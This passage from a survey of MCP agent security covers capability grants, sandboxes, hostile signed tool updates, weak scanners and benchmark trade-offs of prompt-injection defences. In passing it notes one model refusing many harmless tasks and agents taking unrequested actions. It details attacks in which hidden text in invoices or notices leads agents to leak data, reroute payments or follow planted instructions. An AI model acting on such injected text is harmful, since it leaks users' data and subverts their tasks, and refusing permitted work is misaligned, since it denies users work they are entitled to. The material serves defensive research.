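His example is a coding task that carries a timeout setting from one source file into another. A *task contract*, written in advance, lets the agent use the first file and its tests from the start and lists the second file as available on request. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO supplies handles for reading and changing it from the next step on. Once the tests pass, the handles disappear from the model's list of tools, and PORTICO rejects any attempt to use them. The model can still refer to the file by name, but the name gives it no access. The contract forbids access to a set of packaging notes throughout the task.

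PORTICO determines when a subtask begins or ends using events from trusted sources, such as a test that it launched itself, a step in the surrounding workflow or a decision by an authenticated person. The model can't make this decision. Its explanation for a request counts only as a suggestion, and its claim to have finished has no effect. Once a grant has closed, only a new trusted event can justify another.

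Withdrawing a handle may not stop a call that is already under way. A system that runs several calls at once must recheck the handle just before each call takes effect, or finish one call before it processes the next event.

In the invoice task, the contract could release the mail handle only after the recognition server had replied, and withdraw it after one message. The agent would then have no mail capability with which to follow instructions in a document it opened later.

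### Misuse within a grant

A deceived model can still misuse whatever it holds. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent a leak to a destination that the agent may use and the attacker can observe. The recognition server is such a destination. If the worker asked the agent to compare the invoice with the salary budget, the agent would hold both the payroll files and the right to call the server, and hidden text could lead it to put salaries in the next call. *DelegateGuard* concludes that capabilities have to be combined with checks on content and rules for releasing secret data.

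Supporters of capabilities accept this but point out that capabilities limit the damage, since an agent with access to only one invoice can leak only that invoice. The same limit helps when there is no attacker, because agents sometimes take actions nobody requested. Rashidi cites a measurement that found harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and notes that none of the capability research he reviewed addresses them.

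An attacker can also change the arguments of a permitted call, for example by replacing the recipient of a payment. The host can prevent this by fixing the argument in the capability, as `mail_1` does, or by checking its source, as AgentCap does. Neither method works for the invoice total, which has to come from the untrusted document. Suresh and Gao found that some attacks that got past AgentCap changed arguments the policy didn't protect, or entered through unlabelled fields. Others needed no tool, because their goal was to change the agent's answer to the user.

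### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

If the worker asks her agent to deal with her inbox, nobody knows beforehand whom it will need to answer. A capability to write to anyone restores the ambient authority that the design was meant to remove, while a capability limited to listed people makes the agent stop whenever it needs to write to someone else.

The usual reply is to let the agent ask for more rights as it works. PORTICO allows this, but only for resources that the contract already lists. CapScope can show the user a refused call and let her approve one additional right, through a channel that the model can't write to. This brings back the consent prompt but improves it, because her answer grants a right to one named thing instead of approving a whole tool. It doesn't protect against a user who approves everything, although each careless approval now does less harm.

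Splitting the work among sub-agents also helps. One sub-agent could read a single email and have permission only to reply to its sender. This would suit ordinary correspondence, where most replies go to the sender. It wouldn't suit an email that asks the sub-agent to forward a document to a third person, a request an attacker would also make.

### Issuing the first capability

Every chain of delegation begins with someone who already has broad rights and decides what to hand over.

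| Design | Who decides on the first grant | What the decision relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Powerbox | The user | Her choice in a trusted dialog |
| AgentCap | The author of the policy | Knowledge of the tools and the tasks |
| CapScope | A model, within limits that host code checks | The user's request and the names of files |
| TACIT | Whoever writes the agent's environment | A human review before the agent starts |
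| PORTICO | The author of the task contract | The scope of the task and the rules of the project |

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 permission systems. Six let users write the rules in ordinary language, and five predict the rules from context.

Mistakes at this stage carry through to later stages. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that PORTICO inherits any errors in its contract, and CapScope's first model call sometimes left out a right that the repair needed. Rules can also conflict. Suresh and Gao's analysis tool found a customer-service policy in which an agent could never use its right to delete a customer, because doing so required a second right that the policy forbade the agent to hold at the same time.

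Hostile servers can also supply some of the information on which the first grant depends. Suresh and Gao wrote their test policies from the tools' schemas and descriptions of the users' tasks. A stranger who runs a server writes its schema and can request too much access, as with a sandbox manifest. CapScope's first call never reads a file's contents, but an attacker who can add files to the project chooses their names, and Bouras and colleagues did not test that attack.

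With the powerbox, the worker picks the invoice and the accountant in the host's own dialogs. This avoids both problems because neither the server nor the model takes part in the choice. When she is away, her employer has to make those choices beforehand, for example by setting up an agent that can read one folder of invoices and write only to the accounts department.

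## Do signatures, scans and sandboxes show how a server will behave?

Even a narrow capability gives a server some data, so whoever grants it needs to know what the server will do with that data. In published tests, signature checks rejected forgeries and sandboxes blocked connections to unapproved addresses. Neither stopped a publisher with a valid signature from sending data to an approved address. In independent tests, scanners missed most of the hostile code.

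### Forged clearances and disguised tool names

Metere tested the two gates in his own design, the signed clearance and the list of permitted tools. He signed a valid clearance, then changed one thing at a time, for example by removing the signature or raising the clearance level after signing. The host admitted both valid documents and refused all 12 invalid ones, each at the check meant to catch it. He also tried 31 disguised tool names, such as a permitted name with a second command attached or with a letter swapped for a lookalike from another alphabet. The host refused them all and sent nothing over the network.

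He then had a small language model, Llama 3.2, invent more attacks. It produced 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 forged clearances, and the host refused every one. The run confirms that the code follows its rules, but the large numbers add little, because the host accepts a name only if it matches the list exactly and a clearance only if the signature verifies. Metere himself says a cleverer model would only produce more inventive attempts, which the host would also refuse. The hand-written tests were more useful because they exposed the copied-clearance weakness that he later fixed.

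In another trial, with Google's live mail server, the host forwarded a call to a permitted tool and refused a call to an unlisted one before contacting Google.

These tests covered outsiders without an approved key and a misled model requesting a forbidden tool, but not an approved publisher with hostile code. Metere acknowledges that his extension does not by itself stop "a malicious admitted server from misbehaving within its granted tools", and leaves that to other software.

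### Signed tools with hidden code

Aun and colleagues tested what happens when an approved publisher ships hostile code. They built five MCP servers, for documents, databases, web pages, code checking and mail, and wrote 52 signed updates that did the advertised job while hidden code tried to leak data. Every update passed the check against the publisher's stored key.

Each protected document contained a random marker, and everything that reached five test destinations was recorded. A separate program decoded the traffic, including text disguised as hexadecimal or invisible characters, and counted a leak whenever a marker reached a destination that wasn't cleared for that document.

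The researchers gave MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's sandbox, a restrictive policy for a six-call session. The session summarised personnel and board documents, sent an invoice to a text-recognition service and published a summary of a press release. They ran each attack three times under each of the sandbox's seven configurations.

| What the hidden code did | Three configurations without kernel programs | Four configurations with kernel programs |
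|---|---|---|
| Connected directly to the attacker's host | Leaked every time | Blocked every time |
| Kept documents from earlier calls and added them to the next request to the recognition service | Leaked every time | Leaked every time |
| Read permitted files that the call didn't need and added them to the request | Leaked every time | Leaked every time |

In another attack, the hidden code put data in the text it returned. Nothing leaked in MCPGuard's own test program even with every protection off, so that result doesn't show whether the sandbox would stop this attack.

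MCPGuard controls where a process may connect but offers no guarantee about which documents it sends there, and Aun and colleagues don't call this a flaw. The office worker's employer might still assume that permission to contact the recognition company covers only sending it invoices, but a hostile server can use the same permission to send it salary data.

They also had a language model write hidden code for a note-reading tool. They kept 91 variants that returned the same output as the clean tool and leaked a marker when nothing stopped them. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 variants that sent data to the attacker's own host and none of the 20 that used a permitted host. The overall block rate of 78% therefore depends on the mix of variants, and a malicious publisher who expected such a list would use only permitted hosts.

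### One copy for each group of destinations

Their remedy, *germline execution*, accepts that hidden code will run and limits the data that it can reach:

1. At installation, the host verifies the signature and starts the server without any user data. This clean process is the *germline*.
2. For each call, the host reads the labels on the data and the destinations that the tool declares in its signed manifest. It groups destinations that may see the same data.
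3. The host makes one copy of the clean process for each group. Each copy receives only the documents its group may see, and the other documents appear as names with no contents.
4. A *broker*, the only route out of a copy, delivers a request only if it comes from the copy that serves that destination.
5. The host collects the result and deletes the copies.

Suppose the worker asks the recognition tool to annotate an invoice, with a salary sheet for reference. She is allowed to see both documents, but the recognition company is allowed to see only the invoice. One copy of the tool gets only the invoice, and the broker sends its request to the company. Another copy gets both documents and produces the answer for her agent. Hidden code can add salaries only to this second copy's request, which the broker never delivers to the company.

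The broker also compares the two requests. If they differ, it can rerun the server with the same inputs to see whether the restricted document caused the difference. In the tests, four hostile releases produced mismatches, and the reruns proved that three of them had used data the destination wasn't allowed to see. This is direct evidence of how a server behaves, but only for calls that need more than one copy.

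The published rule requires the host to create copies for every declared destination, including those the tool never contacts. If the host created a copy only on contact, hidden code could signal a secret by choosing whether to make contact. Aun and colleagues built a tool that leaked all 64 bits of a secret this way, but it leaked nothing under the published rule.

The main test ran 51 attacks three times each under six setups. Each of the first four setups adds one protection to the setup before it.

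| Setup | Runs that leaked, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature and stored publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| Labels on each reply as well | 108 (70.6%) |
| A sandbox with permitted destinations as well | 51 (33.3%) |
| A new process for every call as well | 15 (9.8%) |
| One clean copy per call, holding all the data | 9 (5.9%) |
| One clean copy per group of destinations | 0 |

With signatures alone, there were 114 leaks, and in six of them the agent forwarded the data and the tool did nothing wrong. Each of the six setups completed all 99 honest steps.

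In a separate test, the model Qwen3-32B chose every tool call. It finished all seven tasks, and nothing leaked under germline execution. A sandbox with labels still leaked data for three of the five hostile releases.

These setups use per-call labels, as CaMeL does. The attack described earlier got a private email past CaMeL's rules for outgoing mail only because Aun and colleagues had declared the tool free of side effects. By default, CaMeL blocked the tool's first call.

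### Speed and assumptions

A call that needs one copy takes 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process each time. Copies run one after another, so a call that needed three took 97.3 milliseconds, barely faster than starting a new process. In the main test, 31 of 33 honest calls needed one copy.

Four official MCP servers ran without code changes and returned the same results as before, except for the current time. The median call took between 39.0 and 110.3 milliseconds, compared with between 1.2 and 18.4 before. When a model drove the session, the median task took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 under the other setups, a difference few users would notice.

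Aun and colleagues prove that what a destination receives can't depend on documents it isn't cleared to see. The proof covers any hidden code and any encoding, but it rests on assumptions:

- The operating system's kernel, the broker, the signature check and the labels are all correct. A salary sheet labelled public gets no protection.
- The clean process holds no user data. The host checks for shared memory and open channels before it makes each copy, and it refused two hostile releases on this ground.
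- Copies can communicate only through the broker. Signals sent through timing fall outside the proof, although running copies one at a time cut the measured timing channel from about 40 bits a second to less than one.
- A tool's ordinary arguments are public. Confidential content has to arrive as a labelled document.
- A destination's reply may contain anything that destination was ever cleared to receive, and the host labels it accordingly.

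The assumption about arguments is hard to meet, since many MCP tools take free text that the model writes. If the model typed a salary into a search box, every copy would receive it. Host developers would need to treat such text as a labelled document.

The host can't copy a remote server that someone else runs, so it can only put the strictest plausible label on each reply. In one test, this blocked three posts by an honest remote tool, while ordinary labels blocked one. The design also lets the recognition company keep the invoice, and it doesn't cover harmful commands, such as an instruction to delete files. The same team wrote the attacks and the defence, so other researchers should try to break the defence.

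### How often scanners are right

Aun and colleagues also scanned their 52 hostile updates. After they disguised the code, a static scan flagged one. A three-call trial run with planted data flagged 28, but missed code that waited for a later call or a particular document.

Other researchers have tested scanners they didn't build. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's MCP Scanner on the tool lists from 731 sessions in which a tampered server did harm and 1,140 in which none did. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the harmful sessions and 16.3% of the others, so its flags did not help identify the harmful ones. The test used only the scanner's pattern rules, not its language-model judge. Those rules check tool definitions, and they missed reworded instructions and changes made only to the code.

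The other outside tests concern *skills*, packages of instructions and code that an agent loads, which spread through similar catalogues. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested three scanners and a simple classifier trained on word counts, using skills from sources that weren't in the classifier's training data.

| Detector | Malicious skills found | Honest skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.55% |
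| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |

No detector found many malicious skills without also flagging many honest ones. If 10 of 10,000 skills in a catalogue were malicious, the word classifier would, at these rates, catch nine or ten of them but also flag more than 6,000 honest skills, which would be impractical to review.

Scanners also disagree with one another. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills they had all examined. Most flags meant "suspicious", and the scanner based on a language model called only one skill malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and no pair of scanners scored above 0.082. All three scanners flagged only 468 of the 35,600 skills that at least one had flagged.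 Blocking every flagged skill would have removed about half the catalogue, while blocking only those flagged by all three would have removed less than 1%.

Because scanners disagree, a pass from one is weak evidence of what another would find. The disagreement doesn't prove that any one scanner is wrong, since each examines different features.

Developers report much better results for their own tools, usually on an easier problem. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that its scanner found 120 of 130 vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms on 130 others. The scanner looks for mistakes in honest code, such as passing a user's text to a command line, and tries to exploit each one to confirm it. A leak that a publisher hides on purpose is not this kind of mistake. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 37 of 41 servers flagged by MCPInspect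 in a hand-checked sample were vulnerable, but this doesn't show how many vulnerable servers the tool missed.

The tests are often small or artificial too. The scanner in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* detected all nine deliberately vulnerable servers in a trial run, but its static analysis found only the two written in Python. Syed tested his scanner, mcp-safeguard, only on examples he built himself, and he lists testing on real servers as future work in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026).

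### Three malicious servers

According to Koi Security, the vendor that exposed the impostor mail server `postmark-mcp`, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly, and version 1.0.16 added only the blind copy to an outside address. The Hacker News (2025) reports that version 1.0.16 appeared on 17 September 2025. OSV's public record of the malware, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from nine days later.

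Koi Security found another case by scanning marketplaces. The package `mcp-runcommand-server`, which lets an agent run commands, was harmless when it appeared on 6 September 2025. An update on 30 September also let someone at an outside address run commands on the user's machine.

A third package, `polymarket-mcp-v2`, stole credentials and added the attacker's login key to the machine during installation, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-10481* (2026). This happened before any tool call or consent prompt.

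The table below is a judgement from how each package worked, since it doesn't come from running the checks.

| Check | `postmark-mcp` | `mcp-runcommand-server` | `polymarket-mcp-v2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from whoever published it | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Proof that the named company published it | Would catch it | No help | Depends on whose name the host expects |
| Scan of the first version | Passes | Passes | Could catch the installation script |
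| Review of each code change | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it | No help if the first version was hostile |
| Stored hash of the tool definition | No help if only the code changed | No help if only the code changed | Too late |
| Sandbox with permitted destinations | No help | Blocks the connection | Works only if it covers installation |

The sandbox does not stop `postmark-mcp` from leaking mail, because the server has to contact the mail service and sends the blind copy through it. Germline execution would not stop the leak either unless the broker checked each recipient, since the mail service is allowed to see the message. The `mail_1` capability, which fixes the accountant's address, would not help because the server adds the extra recipient after the host has made the call. The mail service itself would have to enforce the limit on recipients, for instance by issuing a token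 that can send to only one address.

### Honest publishers with stolen accounts

An attacker can also take over an honest publisher's account, as happened in 2026 with several packages that weren't MCP servers but used the same registries. The Hacker News' *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (2026) describes a hostile release from a legitimate maintainer's account. Socket flagged it six minutes after publication, which is the best evidence here for scanning, but anyone who installed it in those six minutes had already run the malware.

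The public source code had no change matching that release. A host could have noticed this by checking *provenance*, a signed record of the source code and build system that produced a package. The same check could have exposed hostile releases of a memory plugin for OpenClaw. Those releases also came from a known account but bypassed the project's usual build, according to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*.

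Attackers have begun to prepare for provenance checks. *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that malware in a code-editor extension with more than 2.2 million installations contained a full set of Sigstore functions. With stolen publishing tokens, the malware could have released hostile packages with valid signed provenance.

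Other malware avoids registries of MCP servers. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026), from the vendor Endor Labs, describes packages that install their own hostile MCP server on the victim's machine and register it with code editors such as Cursor. Registry scans never reach such a server. A host might block it by refusing any server that its user or employer hadn't approved, provided the malware couldn't also edit the list of approved servers.

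### Testing against publishers who adapt

An adaptive publisher knows which checks a server will face and changes the server until it passes. Existing benchmarks hardly cover this. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) compares three MCP benchmarks and concludes that none addresses supply-chain attacks or servers that change after approval. Acharya and Gupta's own combined design covers 91% of the threats on their list, but they calculated that figure without testing the design.

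A fair test of a scanner would let attackers run it, see the verdict and try again, since real publishers can download Cisco's and Snyk's tools. The test would also cover weeks of real or simulated time, because `mcp-runcommand-server` behaved well for 24 days and would have passed a scan on any of those days.

The attackers would have to keep each tool working, as Aun and colleagues required, because users abandon broken tools. Testers would also need to record what data leaves and where it goes. Counting only blocked connections would miss leaks to permitted destinations, the kind that defeated MCPGuard.

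Tests should also include harmless updates. Reviewers who compare versions will see thousands of harmless changes for each hostile one, and they will stop reading if too many of those changes raise false alarms. The attacks should come from people who didn't build the defence, and testers should repeat them because servers come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* measured 41.6% turnover in three days among servers on the public internet.

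## How much useful work do the controls prevent?

A host could stop every attack by refusing every tool call, so tests of these controls measure both the share of honest tasks that the agent still completes and the share of attacks that succeed. The controls that stopped nearly all attacks usually also prevented a large share of the honest work, though that share varied a lot with the model and the kind of task.

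### Limits on data passing between servers

AttestMCP combines signed certificates and authenticated messages with limits on what data can pass between servers. Maloyan and Namiot tested it on 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 710 from two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote the other 137 for features specific to MCP. The agents ran on three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The agents used four ordinary servers, for files, code repositories, a database and Slack messages, and a malicious server that Maloyan and Namiot built.

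When the same models used the same tools through direct function calls instead of MCP, attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time, compared with 52.8% through MCP. The gap was widest for attacks in which one server's output steered a call to another server, which succeeded 19.7% of the time without MCP and 61.3% with it. Attacks also succeeded more often as servers were added. With one hostile server, the success rate was 58.4% when there were two servers in total and 78.3% when there were five.

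Maloyan and Namiot then measured what it cost to restrict the flow between servers.

| Rule for data passing between servers | Tasks completed | Cross-server attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction (MCP's default) | 94.2% | 61.3% |
| Ask the user about each flow | 87.4% | 31.7% |
| Allow no flow | 61.8% | 8.7% |

The strictest rule prevented about a third of the useful work. It blocks any task that reads a setting from a file through one server and then queries a database through another, and it would block the office worker's invoice for the same reason.

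Asking the user halved the number of successful attacks and reduced useful work by seven percentage points, which looks like the best trade-off. But Maloyan and Namiot assumed that users read each request carefully, and they concede that people may click "Allow" out of habit. A user who did so every time would get roughly the protection shown in the first row. Even with careful users, nearly a third of the attacks worked.

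The headline result is that AttestMCP as a whole cut cross-server attacks to 8.7% and all attacks to 12.4%. The 8.7% matches the result for blocking all flows, but AttestMCP's stated default is to ask the user, which gave 31.7%. The paper does not make clear which rule produced the 8.7%. If it was the strictest one, the corresponding completion rate is 61.8%.

Signatures probably had little to do with the fall in cross-server attacks. A certificate doesn't change what the model does with text it has already read, but a ban on moving data between servers does. Maloyan and Namiot didn't test signatures alone, but they found that a one-line instruction telling the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced cross-server attacks to 47.2%. They also didn't try to get around AttestMCP, so a determined attacker might do better than these figures suggest.

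### Information-flow control on AgentDojo

Most other tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack team. It has 97 user tasks. The attacker's instructions are hidden in the emails, files and web pages that the tools return, but the tools themselves are not malicious.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on it with GPT-4o. FIDES hides untrusted results from the planning model, and they compared it with a plain agent that reads everything. They ran each with and without the label checks that block forbidden calls. The attack counts below exclude cases that the benchmark wrongly scored as successes.

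| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because the planner could open a hidden result and follow instructions in it. The checks stopped every policy violation, whichever agent they were attached to, and hiding results reduced the amount of useful work they prevented. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the plain agent when both had checks. Averaged over the four environments, the plain agent without checks completed 84% of tasks, and FIDES with checks completed 50%.

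A better model narrows the gap. Many failures in the travel tasks came from GPT-4o confusing the names of hidden results. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of these tasks instead of 41%. The test favored FIDES, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if some attack in the benchmark used it. An operator wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and would have to distrust more data or leave gaps in protection.

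CaMeL has its planning model write the whole program before any untrusted text arrives. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated CaMeL's test on the 57 banking, Slack and travel tasks with five models. It used the benchmark's fixed attack and an adaptive one, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the hidden text over six rounds with only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback.

| Model | Tasks completed, no control | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks, no control (fixed / adaptive) | Attacks, CaMeL (fixed / adaptive) |
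|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% / 52.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% / 34.7% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 22.6% / 16.5% | 0.8% / 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% / 8.7% | 1.8% / 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0.3% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0.5% |

CaMeL's protection held on every model, and rewriting the attack made almost no difference. The few successful attacks all occurred in the travel tasks, and some may be false alarms. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that an agent can trigger the benchmark's test for a successful attack just by quoting a hotel review word for word.

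The controls reduced completed work by 25 to 51 points. The reduction would probably be smaller on the full benchmark, because these results leave out the workspace tasks, few of which depend on what a document says.

Stronger models lose less performance when controls are added. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gave 112 professional tasks to teams of agents in which a lead agent hands work to four specialists. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered performance by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The experiment set no rules on where data could go, so the whole loss came from planning before seeing any results. Adding such rules would presumably increase the loss.

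Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to add an exact description of the result format to every tool, because their planner writes code that reads a tool's results before it has seen any. If strangers wrote the servers, someone would have to supply those descriptions or trust the strangers' own.

The same experiments exposed a flaw in CaMeL. When one agent passes retrieved text to another, the second agent treats that text as part of its user's request. In a demonstration, a lead agent was to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the applicant database reached the messaging agent, which also emailed the summary to an outside address, even though each agent was running CaMeL. Passing retrieved data through a separate channel fixed this but lowered the score by another 3.2 points on average.

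Attackers can also plant misleading data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 23.1% of such attacks succeeded against CaMeL with its normal policies and none against its strict mode, which also tracks what an attacker can influence indirectly.

### When a document has to choose the action

The controls mostly prevent tasks in which untrusted content must determine the agent's next step. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the tools return. Sixteen of those are banking or Slack tasks, where FIDES prevented the most useful work.

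One banking task asks the agent to read a file of notices from the user's landlord and follow the instructions in it precisely. Suppose that the notice announces a higher rent. Under FIDES, the task goes like this:

1. The planner calls the tool that reads files. An outsider could have written the notice, so the host labels it untrusted and shows the planner only a variable name.
2. The planner can't tell whether the notice asks for a payment, a change of address or nothing at all. A yes-or-no question to the quarantined model won't settle it, because the possible instructions are endless.
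3. The planner opens the variable, and its context becomes untrusted.
4. It tries to change the rent payment. Payments need a trusted context, so the host refuses.

The landlord was honest, and the user got nothing done. But the host had no basis for deciding differently, because the user had told the agent to obey the file, and the calls would have looked the same if an attacker had written the notice and asked for the rent to go to a new account.

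CaMeL runs into this even earlier, because its planner must write the program without having read the notice. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a test with CaMeL's policy checks switched off, in which the planner got round this by writing a loop that ran the matching tool for each instruction in the file. That gave control to whoever wrote the file. CaMeL's developers treat this case as outside what their system is meant to prevent.

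Agents can still complete other tasks that depend on outside text. In one example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The user has already chosen the action, so the planner needs only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model fills in the date and participants, and the planner passes them on without reading them. An attacker could still get a fake meeting added to the calendar, but couldn't make the agent send a payment instead.

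How people phrase their requests therefore affects how much useful work the controls prevent. If the tenant had asked the agent to change the rent to the amount in the notice, a policy could have allowed the change, and an attacker could have altered only the amount. Most people don't write requests that carefully, and Ma and colleagues argue that leaving out details is the point of delegating.

The same researchers also tested controls on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Progent, which restricts tool calls to a policy that a model derives from the user's request, reduced GPT-4o-mini's task completion by only 3.5 points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it reduced completion from 46.7% to 6.7%. With ROPE, which accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user, the agent still completed 43.3% of AgentDyn tasks, and no more than 2.9% of attacks got through.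 Several of the same researchers built ROPE, so the result needs an independent check, but it suggests that checking a few important arguments prevents much less useful work than fixing the plan in advance.

### Capability systems

AgentCap also checks selected arguments, and it prevented a modest amount of useful work. Suresh and Gao ran it on all of AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, which tests how an agent responds to prepared tool results containing an attack.

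| Benchmark and model | Attacks, no control | Attacks, AgentCap | Loss of honest tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | 5.9 |

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78.4% of the honest tasks and Progent completed 68.0%. Progent's generated policies often allowed only the argument values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

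These figures come from a single run of each setup, and Suresh and Gao had descriptions of the test tasks when they wrote the policies. An employer writing a policy for next month's work wouldn't know the tasks in advance, and would have to choose between a looser policy and more refusals. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses AgentDojo to test a different system for controlling delegated rights, and reports a loss of 13.9 points under strict enforcement with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 8.6 in an interactive mode.

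CapScope gives each sub-agent in a coding team its own rights. Bouras and colleagues tested it on five small Python projects, each with one bug to repair. They hid an instruction in one of five places, such as the project's README file or the output of its tests, and ran every combination of project and hiding place three times under each of four permission schemes. All 300 runs used Qwen3.5-Flash.

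| Permission scheme | Runs in which the injected action happened | Bugs repaired | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions gave almost no protection, since the injected actions were ordinary ones such as running a script in the project. CapScope repaired as many bugs as the single task policy and stopped most of the attacks that policy let through. Only two of its seven failures came from rights that were too narrow. In another two, the agent that ran the tests worked out the right edit, but the agent allowed to make that edit never received it. The remaining three runs fixed the bug and then ran out of time.

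As Bouras and colleagues acknowledge, a test of five small repairs with one model can't show how CapScope would handle a week-long change to a large program, where predicting the necessary rights is much harder.

### Delays

The checks themselves take almost no time. AttestMCP added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message the first time and 2.4 milliseconds once the host had stored the certificate, whereas a model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to answer. Each of AgentCap's checks took under 0.2 milliseconds.

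CapScope more than doubled the mean repair time. Bouras and colleagues didn't measure each cause separately, and setting up the sub-agents may have contributed, but some of the extra time came from what the model did after a refusal. The model tried to carry out the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and in 27 of those it tried more than once. Each attempt added another round with the model, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit. Bouras and colleagues had switched off human approval, and suggest that a person could have ended these loops by rejecting the first attempt, though this would help only while someone was there to answer.

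### Do newer models still need these controls?

Models have become much better at ignoring injected instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested models with no control in place, using their version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Of 949 attacks, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues found that only 1.8% of their adaptive attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL reduced that to 0.5%, preventing about five of 389 attacks, but it also lowered task completion by 30 percentage points, which few users of that model would accept.

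The low rates depend on the test conditions, though. Suresh and Gao measured 33.2% against GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo with its reasoning turned off, while Ma and colleagues measured 6.9% against the smaller GPT-5.4 mini on three of the four suites. The setups differed in several ways, so the cause of the gap isn't certain, but a company that turns reasoning down to save money may not get the resistance in the published figures. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, possibly because the setting looked like a security exercise, and a model can't be hijacked during a task it refuses.

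The attacks were also fairly weak. Ma and colleagues gave their attacker six rounds and told it only about its successes. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, and cite a large adaptive test by other researchers that broke every leading model it covered. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and a server that the agent calls every day could soon make a hundred attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 78%.

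Models remain most vulnerable when requests are vague. Under adaptive attack, GPT-5.4 mini followed the attacker in 3.9% of cases when the user had specified everything, and in a third of cases when the user had left the choice of action to a document. The second group had only 24 cases, so the rate is uncertain, but the pattern also appeared in most of the weaker models. Controls such as FIDES therefore often block the tasks in which the model most needs protection.

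AgentDojo also puts the attacker's text only into results from non-malicious tools, so it doesn't test a server that hides instructions in its own tool definitions.

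## Who decides what each server may do?

In several of these tests, the researchers wrote the policy and knew the tasks in advance. In ordinary use, someone has to decide which signers to trust, which folder a server may read and who may see an invoice. A design that removes consent prompts saves attention only if whoever decides has fewer decisions to make than the user did, or knows more. The decisions can be made by the user, the server's developer, an administrator or a language model.

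### Users

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, measured how often users get a chance to refuse a dangerous call. They examined the source code of 1,000 servers sampled from the official registry and 41 popular open-source hosts and agent development kits. They counted a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, so the office worker's mail tool would count.

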